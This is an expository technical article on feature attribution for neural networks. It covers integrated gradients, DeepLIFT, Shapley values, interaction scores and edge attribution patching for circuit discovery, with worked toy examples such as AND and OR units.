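# Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and hierarchical explanations, and how they handle feature interactions

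## What an attribution is, and what a single score per feature leaves out

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and hierarchical explanations explain a single prediction of a neural network by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a film review. Developers use the scores to find faults in a model, and a doctor could use them to see which part of a scan led to a network's diagnosis. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give each part one score. Hierarchical explanations also score groups of parts, from phrases up to the whole sentence, because parts often work together. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give "not good" as a very simple example, because the two words interact strongly to create a negative sentiment.

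### The basic terms

A feature is one part of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table of patient records. The model is a function f that takes all the features and returns a number. A classifier returns one number for each class, and researchers usually explain the logit of a single class, which is its raw score before the final softmax step turns the scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score because the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

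The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone moves by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes it for every feature. Simonyan and colleagues plotted the size of the gradient at each pixel as a saliency map. The technique is still in textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which describes a pixel with a large gradient as one where a small change would most change the prediction. The argument for using the gradient comes from linear models, where the size of a coefficient is a fair measure of importance. Close to a given image, the gradient has the same role as the coefficient. People who debug linear models usually also multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. The equivalent for a network is gradient times input, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic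 Attribution for Deep Networks*, call a reasonable starting point before showing where it fails.

It fails at the bends in the network, and most of the bends in the examples here come from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU computes max(0, x), so it passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Its gradient is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

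Assigning credit also involves a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For a network, this absence is represented by a baseline (called a "reference" in the DeepLIFT papers), an input that stands for "nothing present", such as an all-black image. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, giving each feature's share of the output relative to the baseline. Completeness, called summation-to-delta in DeepLIFT, requires the shares to add up to f(input) − f(baseline). This matters most when someone uses the output as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums, where shares that didn't add up to the premium would be hard to defend.

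### Two units that no fair division can tell apart

Two small networks, each with inputs a and b, show what a list of shares can and cannot convey. The first is an AND unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), and the second is an OR unit, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The input to explain is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0).

| a | b | AND unit | OR unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
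| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but the AND unit needs both inputs to reach 1, while the OR unit needs only one. The arithmetic on these units below is original to this text and follows from the definitions above.

At (1,1), gradient times input gives the AND unit's inputs scores of (1,1). The ReLU inside the unit receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the gradient with respect to each input is 1. The scores sum to 2, but the output is 1. The difference of −1 comes from the bias, the constant in the formula, which corresponds to no feature. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a more extreme case, a ReLU with a bias of −10. An input just above 10 produces an output just above zero, yet gradient times input assigns a little over 10 to the input and −10 to the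 bias.

Gradient times input fails in the other direction on the OR unit. The ReLU receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, where both its output and its gradient are zero. The attributions are therefore (0,0), and neither input gets credit for the output of 1. This is called saturation, because the inputs have brought the output to its maximum and small changes to them no longer affect it. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated the problem with a two-input network that behaves like the OR unit. Sundararajan and colleagues used a function of one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but is flat from x = 1 onwards. The problem is not limited to toy networks. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) note in *Not Just A Black Box* that the gates in the memory units of recurrent networks have gradients near zero at high and low inputs, although such inputs can be very significant.

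Removing features one at a time doesn't solve the problem. Setting either input of the AND unit back to 0 lowers the output by 1, so the scores are again (1,1). Setting either input of the OR unit back to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other input is enough by itself, so the scores are again (0,0).

The Shapley value, introduced in cooperative game theory in 1953, avoids both failures. For two features, we switch them from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and record how much the output rises at each step. We do this in both orders, and each feature's score is the average of its two rises. In the AND unit, the first input switched adds 0 and the second adds 1. In the OR unit, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each input therefore scores 1/2 in both units, and the scores sum to 1, so completeness holds.

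But the two units now have identical explanations, although one computes "both" and the other "either". This happens with any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable inputs alike, not just the Shapley value. Completeness means the attributions for each unit must sum to 1, and treating the inputs alike means splitting that 1 evenly, so the only possible answer is (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, as Sundararajan and colleagues prove, so it cannot distinguish the units either.

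### What an interaction score adds

The information that has gone missing is in the middle rows of the table, where one input is on and the other is off. Two quantities help to recover it. The joint effect of a group of features is the change in output when the whole group switches from baseline to actual values and everything else stays at the baseline. The surplus of two features is their joint effect minus the effect of each alone:

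surplus = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

This surplus is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the AND unit and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR unit. It distinguishes the two units, while the joint effect is 1 for both. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) build their scores in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* from the same expression. They note that it is zero when the two features do not interact, because adding one feature then has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

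With two features, the Shapley value of each equals its effect alone plus half the surplus. That is 0 + 1/2 for the AND unit and 1 − 1/2 for the OR unit. Both sums are 1/2, so you can't recover either the effect alone or the surplus from the Shapley value.

Features interact when the function cannot be written as a sum of pieces that each leave out one of those features. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) takes this general definition from earlier statistical work. With two features, it means that f(a,b) is not g(a) + h(b) for any g and h. A main effect is the part of a feature's contribution that does not depend on other features. In w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab, the first two terms are main effects and the third is an interaction.

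*Shapley Sets* (2023) works through X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃ at the point (1,1,1), with independent features that average zero. All three features get equal Shapley values, even though changing X₂ or X₃ would have double the impact of changing X₁, and the equal values don't show that X₂ and X₃ act only as a pair. In *Explaining Explanations* (2020), Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee use a network that computes exclusive or, with a large output when exactly one of two inputs is on. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives the same attributions to "both off", where nothing has changed from the baseline, and "both on", where each input would have raised the output by itself but the two have cancelled. If the output is 1 with one input on and 0 otherwise, the cancellation shows up as a surplus of −2. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a more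 extreme case, in which every one of d features receives f(x)/d, whatever its own value.

Researchers now commonly read a positive pair score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, which fits the AND and OR units well. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot be read this way. The sign is a convention, and *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) gives perfect redundancy a score of +1. A single signed number per pair can also fail to represent an interaction. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, study a function of three binary inputs whose output depends on whether an odd number of them are on. Some published indices give every pair a score of zero for this function, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs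 as values of plus or minus 1/4. The proof covers only this minimal case, and the paper does not claim that pair scores always fail.

Whether two features interact can depend on which output you explain. In the 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues considered two inputs that are added together and passed through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. With one input at 100 and the other at 0, the first contributes 0.5 to the sigmoid's output. With both at 100, each contributes 0.25. Before the sigmoid, an input at 100 contributes 100 in both cases. The pair therefore has a surplus of −0.5 in the probability and none in the raw score, which is a second reason to work with logits.

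### From gradients to interaction scores

The study of interactions is older than neural networks. In their survey, Tsang and colleagues trace it to factorial experiments in agriculture at Rothamsted in 1843 and to Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance in the 1920s. Attribution for deep networks began without studying interactions. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used only gradients, which carried information about where objects are in an image. A procedure based on their saliency maps located objects with a 46.4% error in that year's ImageNet challenge, without any training on object locations. The winner's error was 29.9%.

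DeepLIFT followed in 2016, with a fuller version in 2017. It dealt with saturation by propagating differences from the baseline instead of gradients. Integrated gradients, also from 2017, kept the gradients but added them up along a path from baseline to input. Both methods still gave one score per feature. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) objected in *Beyond Word Importance* that this ignores the interactions that make such networks accurate. They introduced contextual decomposition, which scores a whole phrase by separating its contribution from that of the rest of the sentence. For comparison, they computed phrase scores from integrated gradients by summing the scores of the words. The same sum gives 1 for each of the two units.

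Between 2018 and 2020, several research teams arranged scores for groups of features into trees. Agglomerative contextual decomposition extended the phrase scores to image networks and built up the groups step by step. Related methods from 2019 sampled different words around a phrase so that its score would depend less on one sentence. Methods for scoring the interactions themselves appeared at about the same time. Dhamdhere and colleagues generalised the Shapley value to pairs and larger sets, Janizek and colleagues applied integrated gradients to its own output, and Tsang and colleagues proposed Archipelago, which uses one formula to find interactions and another to score them.

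### Where the views part

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions. Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a feature to be absent. In the AND and OR units, this is clear because 0 means "off". But a word can be replaced with a blank, an average word vector, or other words that could plausibly have appeared in its place, and the choice changes the scores.

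People also disagree about what an interaction score should measure. In the OR unit, the pair's joint effect on the output is +1, but its surplus, which shows whether one input's effect depends on the other, is −1. Tsang and colleagues hold that the surplus is good for detecting interactions but a poor guide to their contribution. Axioms have not settled the disagreement either, because, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out, the natural extensions of the Shapley axioms no longer determine a unique score once interactions are scored too.

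Attributions are hard to test because the correct attributions for a trained network are usually unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms after finding that none of the experiments they could think of distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from artefacts of altering the input. Janizek and colleagues partly avoided this problem by simulating data with interactions they had chosen. On ordinary models, attribution methods disagree widely. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

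## Integrated gradients: adding up gradients along a path

To develop integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues began with axioms, properties that any attribution should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them. They did this because they saw problems with existing tests of attribution methods. One common test randomly varies the brightness of the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's output falls. A large fall is supposed to mean that the method found the pixels that mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output could fall simply because the altered image may be unlike the training images. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But a network may have good reason to use the surroundings. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, the leaf also got credit.

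### Two requirements and a formula

One of these properties, sensitivity(a), requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this requirement because of saturation. Two older image methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also fail it because they pass credit back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is on at the input.

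The other is implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. Training can produce different weights for the same function, and an explanation shouldn't depend on which weights it produced. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function, while DeepLIFT lacks it.

Integrated gradients has both properties. For a baseline x′ and an input x, its formula is:

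IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, every feature moves in a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value. With a black baseline, the picture gradually brightens. A feature's attribution is its average gradient along this path, multiplied by the total change in its value.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output at point t on the line. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives the attributions, so they add up to f(x) − f(x′).

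The bends in a ReLU network complicate this proof, because there is no gradient at a bend. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the original proof assumed too little about the function. Their corrected proof covers functions whose slope is bounded, including common networks, as long as the path does not run along a bend. The path can run along a bend even for a simple function like max(a,b), where every point on the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) lies on the bend and the integral is undefined.

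The AND and OR units cause no such trouble. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), both inputs equal t. In the AND unit, the ReLU receives 2t − 1, which is negative until t = 1/2 and positive afterwards, so the gradient for each input is 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second. In the OR unit, the ReLU receives 1 − 2t, so the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2 in both units, and each input changes by 1, so every input scores 1/2. Integrated gradients gives both units the same scores because it averages over the whole line, regardless of which half has the nonzero gradient.

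In practice, we approximate the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, which takes one gradient call per point. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%. They advise developers to check that the attributions approximately add up to f(x) − f(x′), and to use more points if they don't. With five points, each input of the AND unit gets 0.6, so the attributions add up to 1.2 instead of 1. With 25 points, they add up to 1.04. A machine translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points because it was highly nonlinear.

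The method requires no changes to the network and has been used to find real faults. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, several atoms got identical attributions although their neighbours differed, because the architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. This is good evidence for the method, because anyone could confirm the fault by looking at the architecture. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the attributions showed that the name "charles" triggered the "yes or no" type.

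### Is it the only method with these properties?

Many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and each gives a different attribution method. These are called path methods, and they all satisfy completeness. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the choice of path with the product ab and a curve from (0,0) to (1,1), with a on the horizontal axis. The attribution of a is the area under the curve, and that of b is the area above it. The two always add up to 1, the area of the square, but how that total is divided depends on the curve. The inputs get equal credit only if the curve splits the square in half, as the straight line does.

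Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line using three more axioms:

- Sensitivity(b): a feature that the function does not depend on gets an attribution of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

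They cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman from cost-sharing economics, where integrated gradients was already known as the Aumann-Shapley method. They read it as showing that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance. They then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Their proof takes a path on which one input gets ahead of another and constructs a function that multiplies the two only over that stretch. The lagging input then gets more credit, although the function treats both alike.

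Both parts of the argument had gaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that Friedman's theorem assumes costs never fall when demand rises and cost shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. This also allows paths along which an input's value reverses direction.

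One path for the AND unit goes once around the square, from (0,0) to (1,0), (1,1), (0,1) and back to (0,0), and then straight to (1,1). On the loop, b gets 1 for rising while a is at 1, and a gets −1 for falling while b is at 1. The diagonal then adds 1/2 to each. The totals are −1/2 for a and 3/2 for b, which still sum to 1, but a's score is negative even though raising a never lowers the unit's output. An average over paths that only move forward could not give a negative score here, so the four axioms allow more methods than Sundararajan and colleagues thought.

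Lundstrom and colleagues close the gap with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative attribution if moving any feature towards its actual value never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) are averages over forward-moving paths. The Shapley value is also one of these averages, so singling out the straight line requires a further argument.

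Symmetry preservation alone doesn't justify choosing the straight line. It applies only when two inputs start at equal values and end at equal values. Lerma and Lucas construct a rule that uses the straight line in that case and generally a curve otherwise, and this rule satisfies the definition as written. They call it artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

In 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved four claims of uniqueness that avoid these problems.

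| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Path methods that only move forward | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity(b), symmetric monotonicity; for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity |
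| All attribution methods with a baseline, on smooth (analytic) functions | A fixed rule for products of powers, and continuity |

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change its attribution. This forces the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline, which rules out the construction of Lerma and Lucas. Proportionality means that if a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, each input must get credit in proportion to its value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this makes more sense for investors sharing a return than for the features of a network. Symmetric monotonicity means that if one model rises at least as steeply in one feature as another model does in another feature, everywhere between the baseline and the input, then the first feature must get at least as much credit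 per unit of change.

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides the value of a product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. For example, when both inputs are 2, the function a¹⁰⁰ × b equals 2¹⁰¹, and a gets 100/101 of it. The Shapley value would split it evenly. Both methods include an effect that the features have only in combination in the features' separate scores.

These theorems do not show that integrated gradients is the best method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best, and suggest using the less common axioms to judge where integrated gradients is suitable. That seems right to me about any such theorem, because a proof that relies on proportionality gives no reason to choose the method to someone who doesn't need proportionality.

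### Noise along the straight line

The axioms also don't guarantee that the gradients along the path are informative. In image networks, integrated gradients often gives credit to scattered pixels that have nothing to do with the object. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, traced part of this noise to the straight path. At each step along it, the output changes by the sum of every pixel's gradient times the change in that pixel. Large positive and negative terms can cancel in this sum but remain in the individual pixels' scores. In one of their images, the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the path, but the gradients stayed large. These gradients were correlated from one point to the next, so they didn't average out, and irrelevant pixels built up scores. The completeness check can't detect this because the scores still add up to the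 correct total.

The scores can also jump when the input barely changes. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the bends in ReLU and max functions make this possible, and that it can't happen if the gradient itself changes smoothly. For example, with the function max(a, b), a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 0.99), a gets all the credit because it is larger along the whole line. Changing the input to (0.99, 1) moves all the credit to b.

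To reduce the noise, Kapishnikov and colleagues let the model influence the path. At each step, their guided version moves only the 10% or so of pixels with the smallest gradients. They compared the attributions with objects that people had marked in ImageNet photographs, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network, the guided path raised the score from 0.655 to 0.712. On 165 retinal scans, however, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the score to 0.863. The best path therefore depends on the images. Comparisons with human markings also have the weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues complained about.

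Another of their tests, which needs no human markings, follows a path from an image through random points and back to the same image. Because the path ends where it began, they argue that every pixel should score zero. Over 10,000 such paths, the guided version's squared error was about a quarter of the plain method's on the same network. The guided path still satisfies completeness, but the steps for a single image can't run in parallel, because each depends on the gradients at the one before. Linearity also isn't guaranteed, since each model has its own path.

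Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpen it, which removes the need to choose a separate baseline. Their main argument is that blurring only destroys features such as edges, whereas a path that starts from random noise can create features that the image never had. The blurred path also shows at what level of detail the network recognises an object. Most of the credit for a steel arch bridge came while the image was still quite blurred, but for a Maltese dog it came near the end, when fine detail appeared.

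### Paths between words

The straight line is harder to justify for text. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, its embedding, and only some points in the embedding space correspond to words. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) give the example of "good" in "the movie was good!", where the line from the embedding of a padding symbol to that of "good" can pass far from any real word. The model never learned to handle such points, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it treats language.

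Their method uses real words near the path as intermediate points, then adjusts the words' coordinates so that each coordinate moves steadily from baseline to input. To compare the methods, they replaced the top-scoring 20% of words with padding and measured the fall in the log-probability of the predicted class. For one small model on film reviews from the SST2 dataset, the average fall was 0.950 with integrated gradients and 1.259 with the new path. The new paths did better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

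The reason they did better is less clear. On another set of reviews, choosing the stepping stones at random from the whole vocabulary gave a fall of 0.834, close to the best version's 0.878 and far above the straight line's 0.446. This suggests that staying near some real word matters more than choosing a word with a related meaning. But the correlation between distance to real words and the test score averaged only 0.32. The test also removes words from sentences, so it has the same problem as removing pixels from images.

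The change of path also affects the completeness check. Adding points along a straight line reduces the error, but each extra stepping stone adds another word and makes the path longer, and the error grew. Sanyal and Ren instead inserted midpoints between the existing stones, which cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9%. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) spaces points evenly along the straight line and then looks for words near each of them.

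*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) raises a different objection, that replacing all the words at once can produce a sentence with another meaning. To keep the context intact, it moves one word at a time from its baseline, preferably the "mask" token used in training many models, and holds the other words at their true values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, a word's total then becomes the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word at its baseline. Before any rescaling, this equals the score from removing one feature at a time, which is (1,1) for the AND unit and (0,0) for the OR unit.

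### Scoring connections inside language models

Researchers now also use integrated gradients to score the internal connections of language models. In circuit discovery, they look for a small part of the network, called a circuit, that carries out a particular task. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges carry activations between them. To test an edge with activation patching, they run the model on a normal ("clean") input but replace the edge's activation with its value from an altered ("corrupted") input. Each edge needs its own run, so testing every edge in a large model takes a lot of compute.

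Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the difference between the corrupted and clean activations by the gradient at the clean input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes its weakness, which is saturation again: where the measured quantity is locally flat, the gradient underestimates edges that matter. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses circuits to edit a model's knowledge, warns that the result is often a broken circuit with important intermediate nodes missing. EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average along the line between the two inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the score of a component c as

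(a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · average of ∂L/∂a_c along the line from x′ to x

where x is the clean input, x′ the corrupted one, a_c the component's activation and L the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The corrupted input acts as the baseline, so the method needs one that matches the clean input position by position.

*MINAR* (2026), which extends both methods to graph networks, notes that EAP-IG with m points takes m times as long as EAP. Researchers therefore use few points. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses five, far below the 20 to 300 recommended for input features. Five points may be enough to rank edges, but they give little reason to treat the scores as exact amounts.

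EAP-IG has become a standard choice. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends it as the default for scoring edges and credits it with completeness, but whether it is complete depends on the version. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, distinguishes a version that moves each layer's activations in a straight line from one that moves only the input. When only the input moves, the activations follow curves, but the formula still multiplies the average gradient by their total change, so the scores need not add up to the change in output. The input-only version nevertheless did at least as well as the other in ten of the eleven results that *MIB* lists for both, and it needs only one interpolation instead of one per layer.

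Changing the path has so far helped less here than in images. *EAP-GP* (2025) proposed a different path to reduce the saturation that remains in EAP-IG, but it takes roughly twice the computation. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared how faithfully the two methods' circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour at different circuit sizes. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, EAP-IG scored 0.87 on a standard model and 0.60 on one trained to resist adversarial inputs, while EAP-GP scored −0.97 and −0.70. EAP-IG also did better on a second task, and after a change in how the circuits were assembled. The evidence is limited to one study of two models.

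Sundararajan and colleagues write in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between features, and edge scores have the same limitation. Suppose the inputs of the AND and OR units are edges, each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching one edge lowers the output of the AND unit by 1 and leaves the OR unit unchanged. EAP estimates both effects exactly. EAP-IG gives every edge a drop of 1/2, because it divides the effect of changing both edges together between them. It corrects for saturation within a single edge, but when one edge can substitute for another or depends on another, its score no longer estimates the effect of patching that edge.

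## DeepLIFT: propagating differences in activation

Integrated gradients computes gradients at many points along a path from a baseline to the input, while DeepLIFT uses only the two endpoints. Shrikumar and colleagues run the network once on the baseline and once on the input, recording every neuron's activation each time. A single backward pass then divides the change in the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the layer before, and so on back to the input features.

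DeepLIFT uses differences mainly because a neuron can carry information even where its gradient is zero. In the saturated OR unit, for example, the output rises because the ReLU falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at (1,1). Differences also don't jump where a ReLU bends, as gradients do. For the ReLU with a bias of −10, an input just above 10 gets a DeepLIFT score equal to the output, which is just above zero. The bias gets no score because it is the same for the baseline and the actual input.

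### Multipliers and the rules for each layer

Let Δx be the activation of neuron x at the input minus its activation at the baseline. If x contributes an amount C to the change in a later neuron t, the multiplier from x to t is C/Δx. It plays the part of a gradient, but over a finite step. When x affects z through several neurons y₁, y₂ and so on, DeepLIFT combines the multipliers with a chain rule like the one for gradients:

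m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→z)

This preserves completeness, so we only need to choose a rule for each kind of layer. The Linear rule covers weighted sums, including convolutions, and its multipliers are the weights. The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. Its multiplier is Δy/Δx, the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. If Δx is close to zero, the gradient replaces this ratio to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

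These two rules are enough for the AND and OR units at (1,1):

| | AND unit | OR unit |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU, from baseline to (1,1) | −1 to 1 | 1 to −1 |
| Output of the ReLU | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 |
| Multiplier of the ReLU | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weights before and after the ReLU | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 |
| Score of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores. As the features move in a straight line, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so Δy/Δx is that ReLU's average gradient along the path. The two methods therefore always agree on a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. They can differ in deeper networks, where DeepLIFT multiplies the average gradients of successive layers and integrated gradients averages the product of the layers' gradients. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural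 Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) treats Rescale as a fast approximation of integrated gradients. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the two are equivalent within a layer.

Ancona and colleagues show that Rescale also reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network with no biases and a baseline of zeros. The input to every ReLU is then 0 at the baseline, so Δy/Δx is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, the same as the gradient. Any advantage Rescale has over gradient times input in a ReLU network must therefore come from biases or a nonzero baseline.

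### When inputs cancel

Shrikumar and colleagues found a weakness in their own Rescale rule with a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0,0) to 1 at the input (1,3). The ReLU receives 0 at the baseline and −2 at the input, but outputs 0 in both cases, so Rescale passes nothing back through it. All the credit goes to x₁ through its direct connection, and the scores are (1,0). Integrated gradients also gives (1,0), because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight path between the baseline and the input.

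Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading, because both inputs are relevant to the result. The ReLU is off at (1,3) only because x₂ cancels x₁, which would have turned it on by itself. Their third rule, RevealCancel, brings this out by separating the positive and negative contributions to a neuron. Let P be the sum of the positive contributions to the neuron's input, N the sum of the negative ones, x⁰ its input at the baseline and f its activation function. The positive side then gets

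Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + P) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + N + P) − f(x⁰ + N)]

and the negative side gets the same expression with P and N swapped. This is the Shapley value with the two sides as its players.

For min(1,3), P is 1 and N is −3. Adding P first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, and adding it after N changes nothing, so the positive side's contribution averages 1/2. Adding N first changes nothing, and adding it after P lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the negative side's contribution averages −1/2. The ReLU enters the formula with a minus sign, so x₁ scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and x₂ scores 0 + 1/2 = 1/2. The Shapley values are the same, because whichever input we switch on second raises the minimum from 0 to 1.

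But RevealCancel does not always match the Shapley value, because features whose contributions to a neuron have the same sign share credit in proportion to those contributions. At (2,1) the AND unit outputs 2, and both contributions are positive. RevealCancel gives 4/3 and 2/3, as Rescale does, while the Shapley value gives 3/2 and 1/2. At (1,1) RevealCancel gives 1/2 to every input of the AND and OR units, so it cannot distinguish the two units either.

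Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same example when they compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value. They call x₁ the critical variable and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other. The answer (1,0) reflects the fact that no small change to x₂ affects the output anywhere along the line, while (1/2,1/2) reflects the fact that setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The choice is less subjective once we know what the scores are for. Someone who drops features that score zero would wrongly drop x₂ if given (1,0), but not if given (1/2,1/2). The surplus of +1 shows that the output needs both inputs, which neither answer reveals.

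### The early experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) tested the rules on handwritten digits from MNIST and on simulated DNA. For the digits, they trained a convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy and asked which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They scored every pixel for both digits, subtracted the new digit's score from the original's, and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (a fifth of the image). They then measured how far the log-odds had moved towards the new digit on 1,000 images of the original digit.

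DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backpropagation methods. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using 10 intervals instead of 5 made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that saturation is not common on MNIST. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse, so the advantage in this test seems to come from the treatment of cancelling inputs rather than the handling of zero gradients, which was DeepLIFT's original selling point. Like other tests that erase pixels, this one gives the network images unlike those it was trained on.

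The DNA experiment was closer to a test of interactions. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short patterns in DNA called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained one network to detect GATA1, to detect TAL1, and to detect whether both were present. For the last task, a good explanation should give both motifs high scores, and higher scores when they occur together.

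Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale all occasionally gave a strong TAL1 motif a total score of zero or less on this task, even though GATA1 was also present. RevealCancel and guided backpropagation never did, but guided backpropagation also gave credit to TAL1 when the task was to detect GATA1 alone. The task is an AND of two motifs, and Rescale treats the inputs of the AND unit equally, so the AND alone doesn't explain Rescale's failures. The trained network may have computed "both" with cancelling inputs, as the min network does. RevealCancel fixed the misses when applied only to the last, fully connected layer, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

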